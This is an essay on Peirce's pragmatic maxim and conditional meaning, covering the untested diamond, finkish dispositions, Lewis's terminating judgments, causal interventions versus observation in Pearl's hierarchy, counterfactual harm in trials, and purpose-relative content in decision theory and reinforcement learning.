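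It is not entirely clear how far Peirce had changed his view, because *Issues of Pragmaticism* offers two explanations of the earlier passage. Either he had glossed over the point because he was writing for a popular magazine, or he had wavered in his own mind. On a Peirce mailing list in 2014, Phyllis Chiasson suggested that he might have clarified his view of hardness without revising it. She dropped the suggestion when fellow member Gary Richmond sent her these two texts and Mayorga's comments on them.

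One of Peirce's several reasons for the new view comes from the wording of the maxim, which refers to effects that might *conceivably* have practical bearings. So although nobody ever scratched the diamond, he said, what matters is whether a plan that relied on its resisting a scratch would have been sensible. For example, a plan to cut glass with it would have been sensible. On this reasoning, which is close to Alston's practicalist reading, the maxim applies to the untested diamond in the ordinary way.

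Another argument from the same article, which Schmidt includes among his sixty-one formulations, goes from meaning to possibility:

1. The meaning of a symbol consists in conditional resolutions about what to do.
2. These amount to conditional propositions, whose "if" clauses are hypothetical.
3. Since meaning consists of such propositions, they must be capable of being true, whether or not anybody thinks so.
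4. So some possibilities are real.

Peirce came to call such a possibility a *would-be*, meaning a real general fact about what would happen under given conditions, whether or not they ever occur. In 1907 he said that no collection of actual happenings can completely fill up the meaning of a would-be. For example, a record of a thousand scratch tests covers only those tests, but "hard" also describes what would happen in the next test and in tests that nobody will make.

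This argument would probably not have convinced Peirce in 1878. He could have agreed that meaning consists of conditionals, and that they can be true when somebody carries out the test, but denied that they are true or false when nobody does. The third premise assumes that they are true or false even then, which he had denied.

*The Two Functions of Pragmatism*, the closing part of Peirce's 1903 Harvard lectures, contains a better argument. Peirce says that anyone who refuses to admit laws into a theory of reality should not admit that any general law really operates, and so should abstain from all prediction, even the most hedged. Nobody can live without making predictions. A nominalist might answer that prediction requires only a pattern in what actually happens. If every diamond that anyone ever scratches resists, then all our predictions about scratching diamonds come true, whatever is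 the case with untested diamonds.

However, the man in the jeweller's shop doesn't yet know whether his sister will wear the ring. He is relying on the stone to resist scratches if she does. The nominalist can promise him that the diamond will resist scratches if she wears it, but has nothing to say about the diamond if she doesn't. It would be odd if the stone's hardness when he bought it depended on what she later decided to do with it.

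Peirce gives a related reason later in *Issues of Pragmaticism*, which is that the diamond's hardness is not an isolated fact. The stone was crystallized pure carbon and highly refractive, and scientists believed that hardness was inseparable from some of these properties. It would be strange if the stone lacked the hardness of all other diamonds only because nothing had rubbed against it. This is the sort of evidence an agent would use. It does not prove that would-bes are real, because some of the other properties are would-bes too, including refractiveness, since the diamond was not refracting any light in the dark of the cushion.

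### Three senses of "could"

If tests that nobody makes can count, it matters which tests an agent *could* make. "Could" may cover only what is within the agent's *present powers*, or whatever is *physically possible*, or whatever is *conceivable*. Let A be a set of possible actions, and let the content of a hypothesis be the list of results it predicts for every action in A. Everything within the agent's present powers is physically possible, and everything physically possible is conceivable, so the three sets are nested:

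A(present powers) ⊆ A(physically possible) ⊆ A(conceivable)

If two hypotheses disagree about an action in a set, they still disagree about it when more actions are added to the set. A criterion that uses the larger set therefore preserves every distinction that one using the smaller set preserves, and perhaps more.

Suppose an agent wants a hard stone and can get hold of three tools for scratching it:

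| Stone | Copper knife | Steel file | Corundum (the mineral of rubies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorite | no scratch | scratch | scratch |
| Quartz | no scratch | no scratch | scratch |
| Diamond | no scratch | no scratch | no scratch |

An agent that has only the copper knife, and takes "could" to mean what it can do now, gives all three stones the same content. If it owns a piece of fluorite, it has what it wants. If it then buys a steel file, the fluorite is no longer hard enough, although the stone hasn't changed, and the agent can make it hard enough again by throwing the file away.

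This reading of "could" would be dangerous in a hospital. *No reserve* differs from *Sound* only in what happens if a surgeon operates, so an agent that wants healthy patients can make a patient with no reserve count as healthy by permanently locking the operating theatre. Fixing the goal's content by the powers the agent had when it first formed the goal might prevent this. But then an agent that started with a copper knife and wanted a hard stone would want only a stone that copper can't scratch, however much it later learned about hardness.

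A test is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, whatever tools the agent owns. This standard covers the diamond in the cotton, since somebody could have pulled it out and scratched it. But it ties meaning to the laws of nature, which an agent may have wrong. Schlick avoided this by requiring only that a speaker be able to describe the test. Two hypotheses may also imply different laws, and then it is unclear which one should determine what tests are possible.

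Peirce's wording covers more than the consequences we can test now. In 1878 he counted circumstances that "might possibly occur, no matter how improbable", and in 1903, in a passage that Schmidt quotes, he said that the relevant consequences are not limited to circumstances we can foresee. The word "conceivably" also suggests the widest sense of possibility. Peirce underlined every word derived from "conceive" when he restated the maxim in 1905, but he gave reasons unrelated to possibility. He wanted to show that he was speaking only of intellectual meaning and was not explaining concepts by mental images.

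Some of Peirce's remarks suggest a limit. In 1903 he said that pragmatism allows any flight of imagination as long as it ends in a possible practical effect. In a 1905 manuscript he wrote that the possible is what can become actual, and that "A possibility which could not be actualized would be absurd". The second remark sounds closer to physical possibility, though it might mean only that a test must not contradict itself.

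Some limit on which tests count is certainly necessary. People can imagine an angel who sees vital essences, and if asking the angel counts as a test, then *Essence* and *Sound* have different contents. A natural limit is that a test must be consistent with the hypothesis it tests. According to *Essence*, the vital essence has no effect on anything, including angels, so asking the angel doesn't count. Operating on a patient with no reserve still counts, even if no surgeon is close enough to do it.

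An agent can use this wide sense to interpret its goal and the narrow one to decide what to do. The surgeon's absence is a good reason to postpone the operation, but the patient is still as ill as before.

### Bodies that change when touched

Peirce considered bodies that are soft until something touches them. They raise a problem for any criterion built on conditionals, because "If you tried to scratch it, you would fail" is true both of a stone that was always hard and of one that hardens at the first touch.

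The philosopher C. B. Martin used cases of this kind to attack the idea that a statement about a disposition, such as being hard or fragile, is just a conditional. For example, calling an electrical wire live seems to mean that current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. In Martin's best-known case, a dead wire is connected to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it, so the conditional is true although the wire is dead. Martin called such dispositions *finkish*. If the device instead makes a live wire go dead the instant it is touched, the conditional is false although the wire is live.

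Health can be finkish too. Suppose a patient has no adrenal reserve, but an implant repairs her adrenal glands the moment they come under strain. If the surgeon operates, her blood pressure will hold, just as it would under *Sound*. The reverse case is closer to real medicine, because a single dose of the anaesthetic etomidate blocks cortisol production for some hours. If a surgeon used etomidate as the only anaesthetic, at a dose high enough to make every patient collapse, even patients whose adrenal glands were healthy before the operation would collapse.

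Martin's objection is serious for anyone who defines a concept by a single conditional, but less so for Peirce, whose maxim covers *all* the conceivable effects. If somebody disconnected the device and then touched the wire, no current would flow. If somebody took out the implant before operating, the patient would collapse. The patient with good glands would not collapse if the surgeon used another anaesthetic. Each of these tests separates the finkish case from the ordinary one, and each could matter to someone. A nurse about to remove the implant, for example, has good reason to care what the patient's glands are like without it.

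David Lewis tried to repair the definition with a better conditional. His version is roughly about what would happen if the thing kept its present internal make-up throughout the test. The dead wire would have to stay dead while the conductor touched it, so no current would flow. This gives the right answer for the wire and for the patient on etomidate. But a follower of Peirce will ask what claims about internal make-up mean, and will expect the answer to be more conditionals.

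Suppose a stone is soft until touched, with nothing that could be disconnected to keep it soft, and anything anyone does to it hardens it before the softness can be detected. If an X-ray could pass through the stone without hardening it, it might reveal a different arrangement of atoms, and the softness would have an effect after all. But if X-rays and every other conceivable probe harden the stone too, then the hypothesis that it is soft until touched and the hypothesis that it is always hard predict the same result for every action, and no criterion based on such predictions can distinguish them. Semioticon considers a similar case, an object that instantly heals every scratch and leaves no sensible effect, and asks how this differs from transubstantiation. A fast camera could detect healing that took a thousandth of a second, but if the healing took no time at all, it is hard to see any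 difference between the two cases.

Peirce's 1878 verdict seems right in this extreme case, because the stone that hardens in time would behave exactly like a diamond if anybody touched it. Someone who wants a hard stone has no reason to pay more for one that was hard all along, since the other will always serve him just as well. The case differs from undetectable pain because nobody feels the softness. Peirce's mistake was to treat the diamond in the cotton the same way, even though an untouched diamond and an untouched lump of clay would behave very differently if anybody touched them.

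### Facts that left no trace

The diamond in the cotton resembles other diamonds that people have tested, but a single past event may have nothing comparable. Peirce asked in 1878 how his account of truth, as the opinion on which all investigators would finally agree, could apply to lost books, forgotten details of history and "the buried secrets". He replied that it is unphilosophical to suppose that a given question would never be answered, however far people carried the investigation. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have said we could ever know what the stars are made of, and asked what science might achieve if it went on for ten thousand years, or a million, or a billion.

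One of Peirce's own examples supports the reply. In 1907 he mentioned the question of whether Richard III was humpbacked. In 2012 archaeologists dug up the king's skeleton from under a car park in Leicester and found that its spine was curved sideways. They could learn this because the bones had survived. More time for research doesn't help if every trace has gone, and Peirce gave no reason to think that every event leaves a trace forever.

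A past event can matter to what somebody should do even if no future experiment can reveal what happened. Suppose a dying mother tells her son which of her two granddaughters, Anna or Ruth, should have her ring. Nobody else hears it. After she dies, he has a stroke and forgets what she said, but he still wants to do as she asked. He ought to give the ring to whichever granddaughter she named. The practicalist reading therefore gives "she said Anna" and "she said Ruth" different contents, because they recommend different actions for the same purpose. Since no future experiment will show which is true, he may have to go by probability, perhaps choosing Anna because his mother was always closer to her.

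An experimentalist could distinguish two claims about which name was spoken only by counting tests that someone could have carried out in the past. For example, if somebody had been listening at the door, he would have heard one name or the other. Peirce could not have given this reply in 1878, when he held that conditionals about what never happened state no facts. He could have given it by 1905, and would then no longer have had to hope that a billion years of science would settle the question. But these conditionals cannot be used to predict anything, and many verificationists wanted a theory of meaning for the sake of prediction.

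Peirce's later statements don't quite cover the ring, because a would-be is general and the mother spoke only once. In the 1907 manuscript that Schmidt quotes, he says that the idea that Richard III was humpbacked, unlike a true intellectual concept, does not by itself lead to any habit or general rule of conduct. He seems to have concluded that the maxim does not give the whole meaning of a statement about a single past fact.

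### Explaining "would"

Even where the maxim applies, it relies on the idea of real possibility without being able to explain it. The maxim explains "hard" by what would happen if someone tried to scratch a stone, but it can explain "would" only through further statements about what would happen.

Experiments do not help decide whether an untested diamond would have resisted a scratch, because someone who thinks it would have and someone who thinks there is no fact about it expect the same result from every diamond that anyone tests. The two people might still behave differently. If the man in the jeweller's shop knew that his sister would never wear the ring, and still wanted the stone to be hard, he would pay extra for the diamond only if he thought that untested stones could be hard. But nobody could understand that wish without already understanding what it is for an untested stone to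 be hard.

In *The Two Functions of Pragmatism*, Peirce said that his doctrine should get rid of ideas that are essentially unclear and support ideas that are clear but hard to grasp. By 1903 he thought the second task was more pressing, above all for *thirdness*, his term for the element of law and generality in things. He objected to the view that the mind adds laws when it forms hypotheses, and that experiments then justify them although nobody ever perceives a law. He argued that this view separates reality from perception and makes it puzzling why perception should have any authority about what is real.

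Peirce himself thought that we perceive generality directly. He said that we perceive an action's conformity to a general intention as much as we perceive the action itself. When we watch someone reach for a cup, for example, we seem to see her reaching for it, rather than seeing an arm move and working out her purpose afterwards. If he is right, people can get the idea of a general tendency from what they see and don't need the maxim to supply it.

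The lecture ends with the sentence about the gate of perception and the gate of purposive action, which Peirce also called a maxim. In *The 1903 Maxim* (2017), T. L. Short argues that this is not just a figurative restatement of the 1878 rule, and that neither maxim states a theory of meaning. The 1903 maxim does add a requirement to the earlier rule, that the elements of a concept come from perception. "Would" might pass the gate of perception in this way. But seeing a woman reach for a cup gives us no reason to think that a diamond burnt in its cushion would have resisted a scratch. We still have to infer that from what other diamonds have done.

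## Observing and intervening

Scratching a diamond is an intervention, but people also learn a great deal by only watching, as astronomers usually must. In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce has an imaginary questioner ask why meaning should rest on experiment and not on observation of every kind. The questioner compares experiment to a jew's harp and contrasts it with "the glorious organ of observation", complaining that an experiment yields only a yes or a no, usually a no, while students of natural history learn more by observing.

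Peirce replied that the richness of phenomena lies in their sensuous quality, which his doctrine leaves out in favour of their bearing on purposes. This is a weak answer, because a table of eclipse dates contains nothing sensuous and has served many purposes, yet nobody had to intervene on the moon to compile it. A better answer would have been that some differences between states of the world show up only when somebody intervenes.

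Peirce's list of the ingredients of an experiment, earlier in the same dialogue, does mention interference. An experimenter "of flesh and blood" starts with a verifiable hypothesis that he sincerely doubts. He has a purpose, a plan and the resolve to carry it out. He chooses certain objects, modifies them by an external act, perceives how the world reacts, and recognizes what he has learned. Someone watching an eclipse could do all of this except modify the objects.

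### Lewis's conditionals

C. I. Lewis spent two years on Peirce's manuscripts after he returned to Harvard in 1920. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)*, this work gave him the last pieces of his theory of knowledge, in which action is part of the form of a prediction. He called the simplest predictions *terminating judgments*. *Lewis, Clarence Irving (1883–1964)* gives their form as "S being given, if A then E", where S is what the agent seems to perceive now, A is an action, and E is an experience that would follow. For example, if I seem to see a doorknob and I grasp it, I will feel something hard and round.

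No number of trials would conclusively establish "There is a doorknob in front of me", so it is not a terminating judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, Lewis's considered view was that such a statement is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of conditionals, each about what would *probably* happen. He thought his emphasis on agency set him apart from the verificationists. Ferrari (2019), in *Lewis and Schlick*, quotes his 1941 complaint that logical positivism largely or wholly omits "relevance to some active intent", and says that Lewis was thinking only of Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle.

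Yet what an agent can do matters very little to meaning on Lewis's own account. In *Experience and Meaning*, Lewis (1934) begins with his watch on the table, where he can run a test simply by choosing to. He then turns to the other side of the moon, an example that Schlick took up two years later. Both hold that a statement can have meaning even if we clearly cannot test it. The A in Lewis's formula can therefore be any action we can describe, which is one of the wider senses of "could".

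The weak point of the formula is the word "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it expresses a *real connection*, an inductively established correlation that lets one observable thing indicate another. Causal connections are only one example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Lewis's view of meaning with a cat that comes running when it hears somebody opening a can, because it takes the sound as a sign of dinner. Suppose the cat learns to step on a button that plays a recording of a can opener. Playing the recording will not produce dinner, even though the sound has always gone with dinner. An agent deciding what to do needs to know what would follow from its own act, and it may not be able to infer this from a correlation between two things it has observed.

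Lewis's former student Roderick Chisholm raised another difficulty in 1948. Suppose a doorknob is in front of me but my fingertips are permanently numb. I will feel nothing hard and round when I grasp it, so the statement about the doorknob doesn't imply the conditional "if I grasp it, I will feel something hard and round." Lewis answered that the conditional concerns only what is probable. Feeling something hard can be probable given the doorknob alone but improbable given both the doorknob and the numb fingers.

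According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply leaves Lewis's larger theory puzzling, because we seem to need knowledge of fingers and other material things before we can judge what is probable. W. V. Quine concluded that only whole theories, not single statements, have consequences for experience. If he was right, no list of conditionals belongs to "healthy" alone. "If the surgeon operates, the patient's blood pressure will hold" follows from her being healthy only together with assumptions about the surgeon, the anaesthetic and the monitor.

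### Predictions in place of hidden states

Conditionals much like Lewis's appear in computer science. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed describing an agent's situation entirely by what it would observe if it did various things. They call a sequence of actions and observations a *test*. The prediction for a test is the probability that the observations would occur if the agent carried out the actions, given everything it has done and observed so far. A *predictive state representation* defines the agent's state as a list of these probabilities for a small set of tests, which are enough to work out the predictions for all other tests.

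Suppose that a patient's blood pressure holds during an operation if and only if she has a reserve of cortisol, and that an injection of the hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands raises her cortisol in exactly the same cases. An ordinary world model would assign probabilities to two hidden states, say 0.9 to *Sound* and 0.1 to *No reserve*. A predictive representation needs only the probability that her blood pressure would hold if a surgeon operated, which is 0.9. This description doesn't refer to glands, but it also implies a 0.9 probability that the injection would raise her cortisol. Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that n tests are always enough to replace a standard model with n hidden states.

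Chisholm's objection about numb fingers is less of a problem here than it was for Lewis, because each prediction depends on the agent's whole history and not only on what it seems to see now. If the agent has had no feeling in its fingers since burning them yesterday, it will predict that it won't feel the doorknob. But the predictions then describe the agent's entire situation, not just the doorknob.

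Predictions of this kind determine what the agent will observe, provided that we know how it behaves. Let π(a | h) be the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. This rule of behaviour is the agent's own, so it is the same whichever hypothesis about the world is true. Let p(o | h, a) be the action-conditional prediction, the probability of observing o if the agent takes a after h. The probability of a whole run of actions and observations is then:

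P(a₁o₁ … aₙoₙ) = π(a₁ | h₀) · p(o₁ | h₀, a₁) · … · π(aₙ | hₙ₋₁) · p(oₙ | hₙ₋₁, aₙ)

Here h₀ is the history at the start, and each later h adds the latest action and observation. If two hypotheses assign the same value to every p, every factor in the product is the same, and so is the probability of every run. The probability of a series of observations is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that contain it, so that is the same too. Therefore, if two hypotheses make the same action-conditional predictions, they also make the same predictions about what the agent will observe.

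The converse is false. If the agent never takes action a after history h, then π(a | h) = 0, so every run that includes a after h has probability zero, whatever the value of p(o | h, a). Two hypotheses can therefore assign completely different outcomes to this action and still predict the same observations. *Sound* and *No reserve* are two such hypotheses on a ward where nobody ever operates.

An agent can also lose information about actions it does take if it records only what it sees. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between two buttons, one of which turns on a lamp. The lamp comes on half the time whichever button works, so the agent can't tell from a record of the lamp alone which one does.

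The proof assumes that the agent chooses its own actions based only on its history. If someone else chooses the actions, perhaps using information the agent lacks, the agent may be unable to separate the effects of an action from the reasons for it.

### Health and the green light

Each room on a large ward contains one patient and a device with a light, which is sometimes green and sometimes off. An agent that looks into many rooms without touching anything finds the following:

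| | Light green | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Patient healthy | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Patient ill | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Half the patients are healthy. Where the light is green, the proportion is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. At least three causal models fit these figures perfectly:

- *Sensor*: the device detects health, so a patient's being healthy makes the light more likely to turn green.
- *Lamp*: the device is a treatment, so the green light makes the patient more likely to be healthy.
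- *Damp*: neither affects the other, but damp affects both. Half the rooms are damp, and everyone in them is ill, while everyone in the dry rooms is healthy. Damp also corrodes the wiring, so the light is green in 80% of the dry rooms and only 20% of the damp ones.

The agent can't see the damp. It can, however, force the light to be green, or cure a patient with a drug, and watch what happens:

| Model | Chance of health where the light is seen to be green | Chance of health if somebody forces the light green | Chance of a green light if somebody cures the patient |
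|---|---|---|---|
| *Sensor* | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *Lamp* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *Damp* | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a model's content is only its passive predictions, the three models have the same content. But an agent that wants healthy patients needs to know which one is true. If it turns on the lights in a hundred rooms, it can expect eighty healthy patients under *Lamp*, but only the usual fifty under *Sensor* or *Damp*.

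Forcing the light green can't separate *Sensor* from *Damp*, because neither model gives the light any influence over health. To separate them, the agent has to change the patient's health, without affecting the light in any other way, and see whether the light changes. Suppose *Damp* is true and the agent cures patients by moving them and their devices to dry rooms with new wiring. More of the lights will then turn green, just as they would under *Sensor*. A drug that acts only on the patient avoids this problem.

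Looking into more rooms wouldn't help, because the same joint probabilities can always be split up in two ways:

P(H, G) = P(H) · P(G | H) = P(G) · P(H | G)

The first way suits a model in which health comes first and influences the light, while the second suits a model in which the light comes first. With more variables, any order will do. People often infer causes from passive data, but they have to assume something more, for instance that the simplest model is true. Seeing which event happens first helps only a little, since a barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it.

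Even an external act on Peirce's list may not be enough. Suppose a nurse forces the light green only in rooms where the patient looks well. Her green lights will coincide with health even under *Sensor*, although she has modified the device in each of those rooms. She should choose the rooms by coin toss. Peirce's list doesn't require random selection, but he knew about the need for it from his own laboratory work. For *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), he and Joseph Jastrow tested how well people can tell slightly different weights apart, and shuffled playing cards to decide the order of the trials.

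The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(H | G) for the chance of health when we see that the light is green, and P(H | do(G)) for the chance of health when someone has made it green. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie sort causal questions into three levels. The lowest level is about what to expect on *seeing* something, the next is about what to expect on *doing* something, and the top is about what *would have* happened if we had acted differently. The green light shows that answers at the lowest level don't always settle questions about doing. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, complete information about one level doesn't settle every question at the level above. So even if we knew what every experiment would show, we might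 not know what would have happened otherwise.

### Harm that a trial cannot find

Doctors are testing a treatment for a dangerous illness, and they toss a coin to decide which patients get the treatment. Let X be 1 if a patient gets the treatment and Y be 1 if she recovers. Let U be a hidden fact about her, equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the coin. In one model, *Idle*, Y = U, so the treatment does nothing. In the other, *Swap*, Y = X xor U, so she recovers if exactly one of X and U is 1.

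| Model | U = 1, untreated | U = 1, treated | U = 0, untreated | U = 0, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Idle* | recovers | recovers | dies | dies |
| *Swap* | recovers | dies | dies | recovers |

In both models, half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated ones. A trial with a million patients would give the same result under either. But in *Swap*, the treatment reverses what happens to every patient. If doctors gave it to a hundred people, they would save about fifty who would have died without it and kill about fifty who would have recovered.

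An agent that cares only about the number of survivors can ignore the difference between *Idle* and *Swap*, since it should expect fifty either way, but the difference matters to an agent that wants to harm nobody, at least if harming people means making them worse off than they would have been. Such an agent can give everyone the treatment under *Idle* without harming anyone, though doing so would be wasteful. It should not do so under *Swap*.

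A trial does set limits on how many people a treatment harms. Let p₀ be the proportion of patients who recover without the treatment and p₁ the proportion who recover with it. The people it harms are those who would recover without it and die with it, so they can't make up more than p₀ of all patients, or more than 1 − p₁. If p₀ is greater than p₁, they must make up at least the difference:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ proportion harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

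With both rates at 0.5, the proportion of patients harmed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and *Idle* and *Swap* are the two extremes. If instead 90% of patients recovered with the treatment, it could harm at most 10%. The problem is therefore worst for treatments that seem to make little difference on average.

Passive observation can sometimes supply what the trial leaves out. Suppose the doctors now let a hundred new patients choose for themselves. Fifty choose the treatment, fifty decline it, and all hundred recover. The trial showed that only about fifty of them would have recovered if everybody had received the treatment. The fifty who chose it did recover, so the others would have died if they had taken it. *Idle* must be false, because if it were true, half the patients would have died whatever they chose. Perhaps the patients could feel which choice was right for them. Peirce's questioner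 was therefore right that observation can sometimes reveal what an experiment doesn't, though this conclusion required both the observation and the trial.

Doctors can also run an experiment in which they ask each patient what she would choose and then toss a coin to decide what she gets. If *Swap* is true and patients' inclinations are as good as in the last example, those who want the treatment will recover if they get it and die if they don't. Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl described this kind of procedure in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015). In *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), Arvind Raghavan and Bareinboim gave a general method for working out which facts at the top of Pearl's hierarchy an experimenter could sample directly. They assume that nobody can go back in time and treat the same patient differently, so an experimenter can't observe one patient's outcomes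 both with and without the treatment on the same occasion.

### General kinds

Peirce wrote in 1905 that his maxim concerns "general kinds of experimental phenomena", not single experiments. He explained that when physicists speak of Hall's phenomenon, they mean what will happen to anyone who fulfils certain conditions, not something that once happened to somebody in a laboratory. This might seem to exclude any claim about what would have happened to one particular patient. Whether it excludes the distinction between *Idle* and *Swap* depends on what U is.

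If U is a gene, there is no difficulty. "Patients with this gene recover if nobody treats them and die if somebody does" is as general as Hall's phenomenon, and a doctor can test it by sorting patients by gene before treating them. The same is true if U is a passing condition, such as a hormone level on the day of treatment. The original trial couldn't separate *Idle* from *Swap* because it varied only the treatment. Peirce's maxim covers every conceivable experiment, including those that would detect the gene, even if nobody has discovered genes yet. In real medicine, U would nearly always be a gene or a condition of this kind.

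At the other extreme, nothing in the patient may correspond to U, and her recovery may be pure chance, with a probability of one half whether or not she is treated. In 1910 Peirce explained the probability that a die will land a certain way as a would-be of the die, rather like a habit. On this account, each patient has one would-be of recovering half the time with the treatment and another of recovering half the time without it. Both would-bes are the same in *Idle* and *Swap*, so Peirce's restriction does remove the distinction between them. Plausibly it should, because the treatment changes nobody's chances and there may be no fact about who would have recovered without it.

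In the hard, intermediate case, U is a definite fact about each patient, but nothing she feels and no conceivable test would reveal it. The claim that the treatment reverses everyone's outcome is still general, but it is not *experimental*, because testing it on anyone would require both treating her and not treating her on the same occasion. Alston's practicalist reading still distinguishes the models, because someone who wants to harm nobody ought to avoid the treatment under *Swap* but not under *Idle*.

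This wish involves only recovery, death and what would have happened otherwise, so it contains no mysterious ingredient, unlike a wish to give someone a vital essence. Peirce already needed facts about what would have happened in the case of the diamond in its cushion. But we had better evidence about the diamond, because other diamonds all resist scratches. Half the untreated patients recover and half die, so we can't learn from them which group a particular treated patient would have joined.

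The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) that his colleagues should avoid claims of this kind, because no data can test them and good decisions don't require them. This advice is sound for anyone who cares only about how many patients recover, but someone who wants never to harm anybody can't follow it without changing what he wants. He might do better to settle for never making anyone's chances worse, which he can at least investigate.

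### The verificationist's reply

Verificationists will say that they never meant to exclude experiments. Schlick noted that people had called his view the "experimental theory of meaning". His most famous example was Einstein's explanation of what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time, which describes an experimental method for finding out whether they do. So *Sensor*, *Lamp* and *Damp* have different meanings by Schlick's standard as well as Peirce's.

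Verificationists also disagreed about how much a tester has to do. According to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, the physicist P. W. Bridgman held that the meaning of a term is a set of operations, such as those for measuring a length with a rod. Schlick accepted waiting as a legitimate way to verify a statement about the future. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) called a sentence *testable* if we know a procedure for testing it, and *confirmable* if we know only what observations would confirm it. For example, we know what we would see if a certain kind of earthquake brought down the hospital, but not how to cause such an earthquake. Carnap considered several requirements of testability and of confirmability, and thought that choosing between them was a practical decision about what sort of language to use.

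The reply succeeds against Lewis's claim that agency separates the two schools, at least for distinctions between hypotheses. If verification includes every conceivable experiment, Peirce's talk of action adds no distinction that an experiment could reveal.

A practical gain still remains, because an agent has less freedom than Carnap had in choosing a language. It has to compare its options to decide what to do, so it needs a prediction for each one, including those it will reject. Suppose a hospital has years of records of green lights and healthy patients and is thinking of buying more of the devices. The records verify beyond reasonable doubt that green lights go with health. A manager who followed Peirce and asked what bearing this had on practice would also want to know what happens to a patient when somebody turns the light on.

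## Conduct under one purpose and under every purpose

What the manager should do about the green lights also depends on what she wants. If *Lamp* is true and she wants healthy patients, she should buy more of the devices. If she is secretly working for a rival hospital, she should buy none. So someone who sees her order a hundred devices can't tell what she believes about them without knowing what she wants.

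Any theory that explains belief by conduct has the same problem. Suppose a nurse gives a patient cortisol before an operation. She may believe *No reserve* and want the patient to live, or she may believe that the patient's glands are fine and the extra hormone will do harm, and want to harm the patient. Both explanations fit what she did. Chisholm and Peter Geach each raised this objection in 1957 against philosophers who wanted to define beliefs as dispositions to behave.

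The objection is especially awkward for valued concepts. Suppose we want to find out whether "healthy", as the nurse uses the word, means having steady numbers or having glands with a reserve. We watch her try to keep a patient healthy. We can infer her beliefs from what she does only if we know what she is trying to bring about, and all we know is that she wants the patient to be healthy. So we seem to need to know what the word means before we can learn its meaning from her conduct.

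### Every situation and every purpose

Peirce wrote in 1905 that meaning must guide conduct "to every purpose", which rules out meanings that apply only "when one entertains this or that special design". Schmidt's collection contains two similar statements. In one, also from 1905, the content of a symbol is the total rational conduct that would follow from accepting it, "conditionally upon all the possible different circumstances and desires". In the other, from 1903, two conceptions differ only if one of them, combined with other conceptions and intentions, might lead us to act differently than the other would. The two statements agree about when meanings differ, because two totals of conduct differ exactly when the conduct differs for at least one combination of circumstances and desires.

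On this view the desire belongs in the "if" clause. We ask what the nurse would do if she wanted the patient to live, if she wanted the patient dead, and so on for every purpose anybody could have. We don't need to know what she actually wants, just as we don't need to know whether anyone will scratch the diamond.

To make this exact, let 𝒰 be a class of utility functions. For a hypothesis h and a function U in 𝒰, let Best(h, U) be the set of plans with the highest expected score according to U if h is true. Then:

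h and h′ have the same content relative to 𝒰 exactly when Best(h, U) = Best(h′, U) for every U in 𝒰.

As with possible tests, adding functions to 𝒰 can only add distinctions. "Every purpose" seems to call for the largest possible class, but how much the criterion preserves also depends on what the utility functions assign scores to.

### One purpose

The smallest useful class contains a single function. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to give every surgical patient a dose of cortisol. The hypothesis *Rare* is that 1% of its patients have no reserve, and *Common* is that 20% have none. Patients with no reserve die during the operation if they don't get the dose, and everybody who gets it survives. The table gives the expected loss per patient, counting a death as 1.

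| Hypothesis | No dose | Dose, if only deaths count | Dose, if side effects count as 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rare* | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| *Common* | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |

If the hospital cares only about deaths, it should give the dose under either hypothesis. *Rare* and *Common* therefore have the same content relative to this purpose, even though 10 patients in a thousand would die without the dose under *Rare* and 200 would under *Common*. If the hospital also cares about side effects, it should give the dose under *Common* but not under *Rare*, so the two hypotheses differ in content relative to that purpose.

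Engineers sometimes want a criterion that serves one purpose. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, treat messages as equivalent when they lead the receiver to the same optimal action. The sender then needs to transmit only which action is best, which never takes more bits than transmitting the message's full meaning and often takes fewer. If the hospital cared only about deaths, the laboratory would not need to report which hypothesis was true, because the best action would be the same either way. The hospital would need that information if it later started to care about side effects.

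Computer scientists have studied the same idea for agents that learn a world model. In Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the question is which features of the world an agent with limited memory should bother to model. Let v be a function that gives each state a value, and let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. A *Bellman update* works out a new value for each state by looking one step ahead:

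T(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state if the agent follows π, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination of policy and function from those sets. An agent that will use only those policies and functions can pick whichever model is easier to learn.

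As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. Grimm and colleagues also show how quickly this happens. With ten states and three actions, it takes 270 independent numbers to describe how the world changes. If a model must agree with the truth for three suitably independent policies and five independent functions, at most 150 of these numbers remain free. With ten independent functions, none remain free. The functions represent purposes here, although many of them are not the value of anything the agent could pursue.

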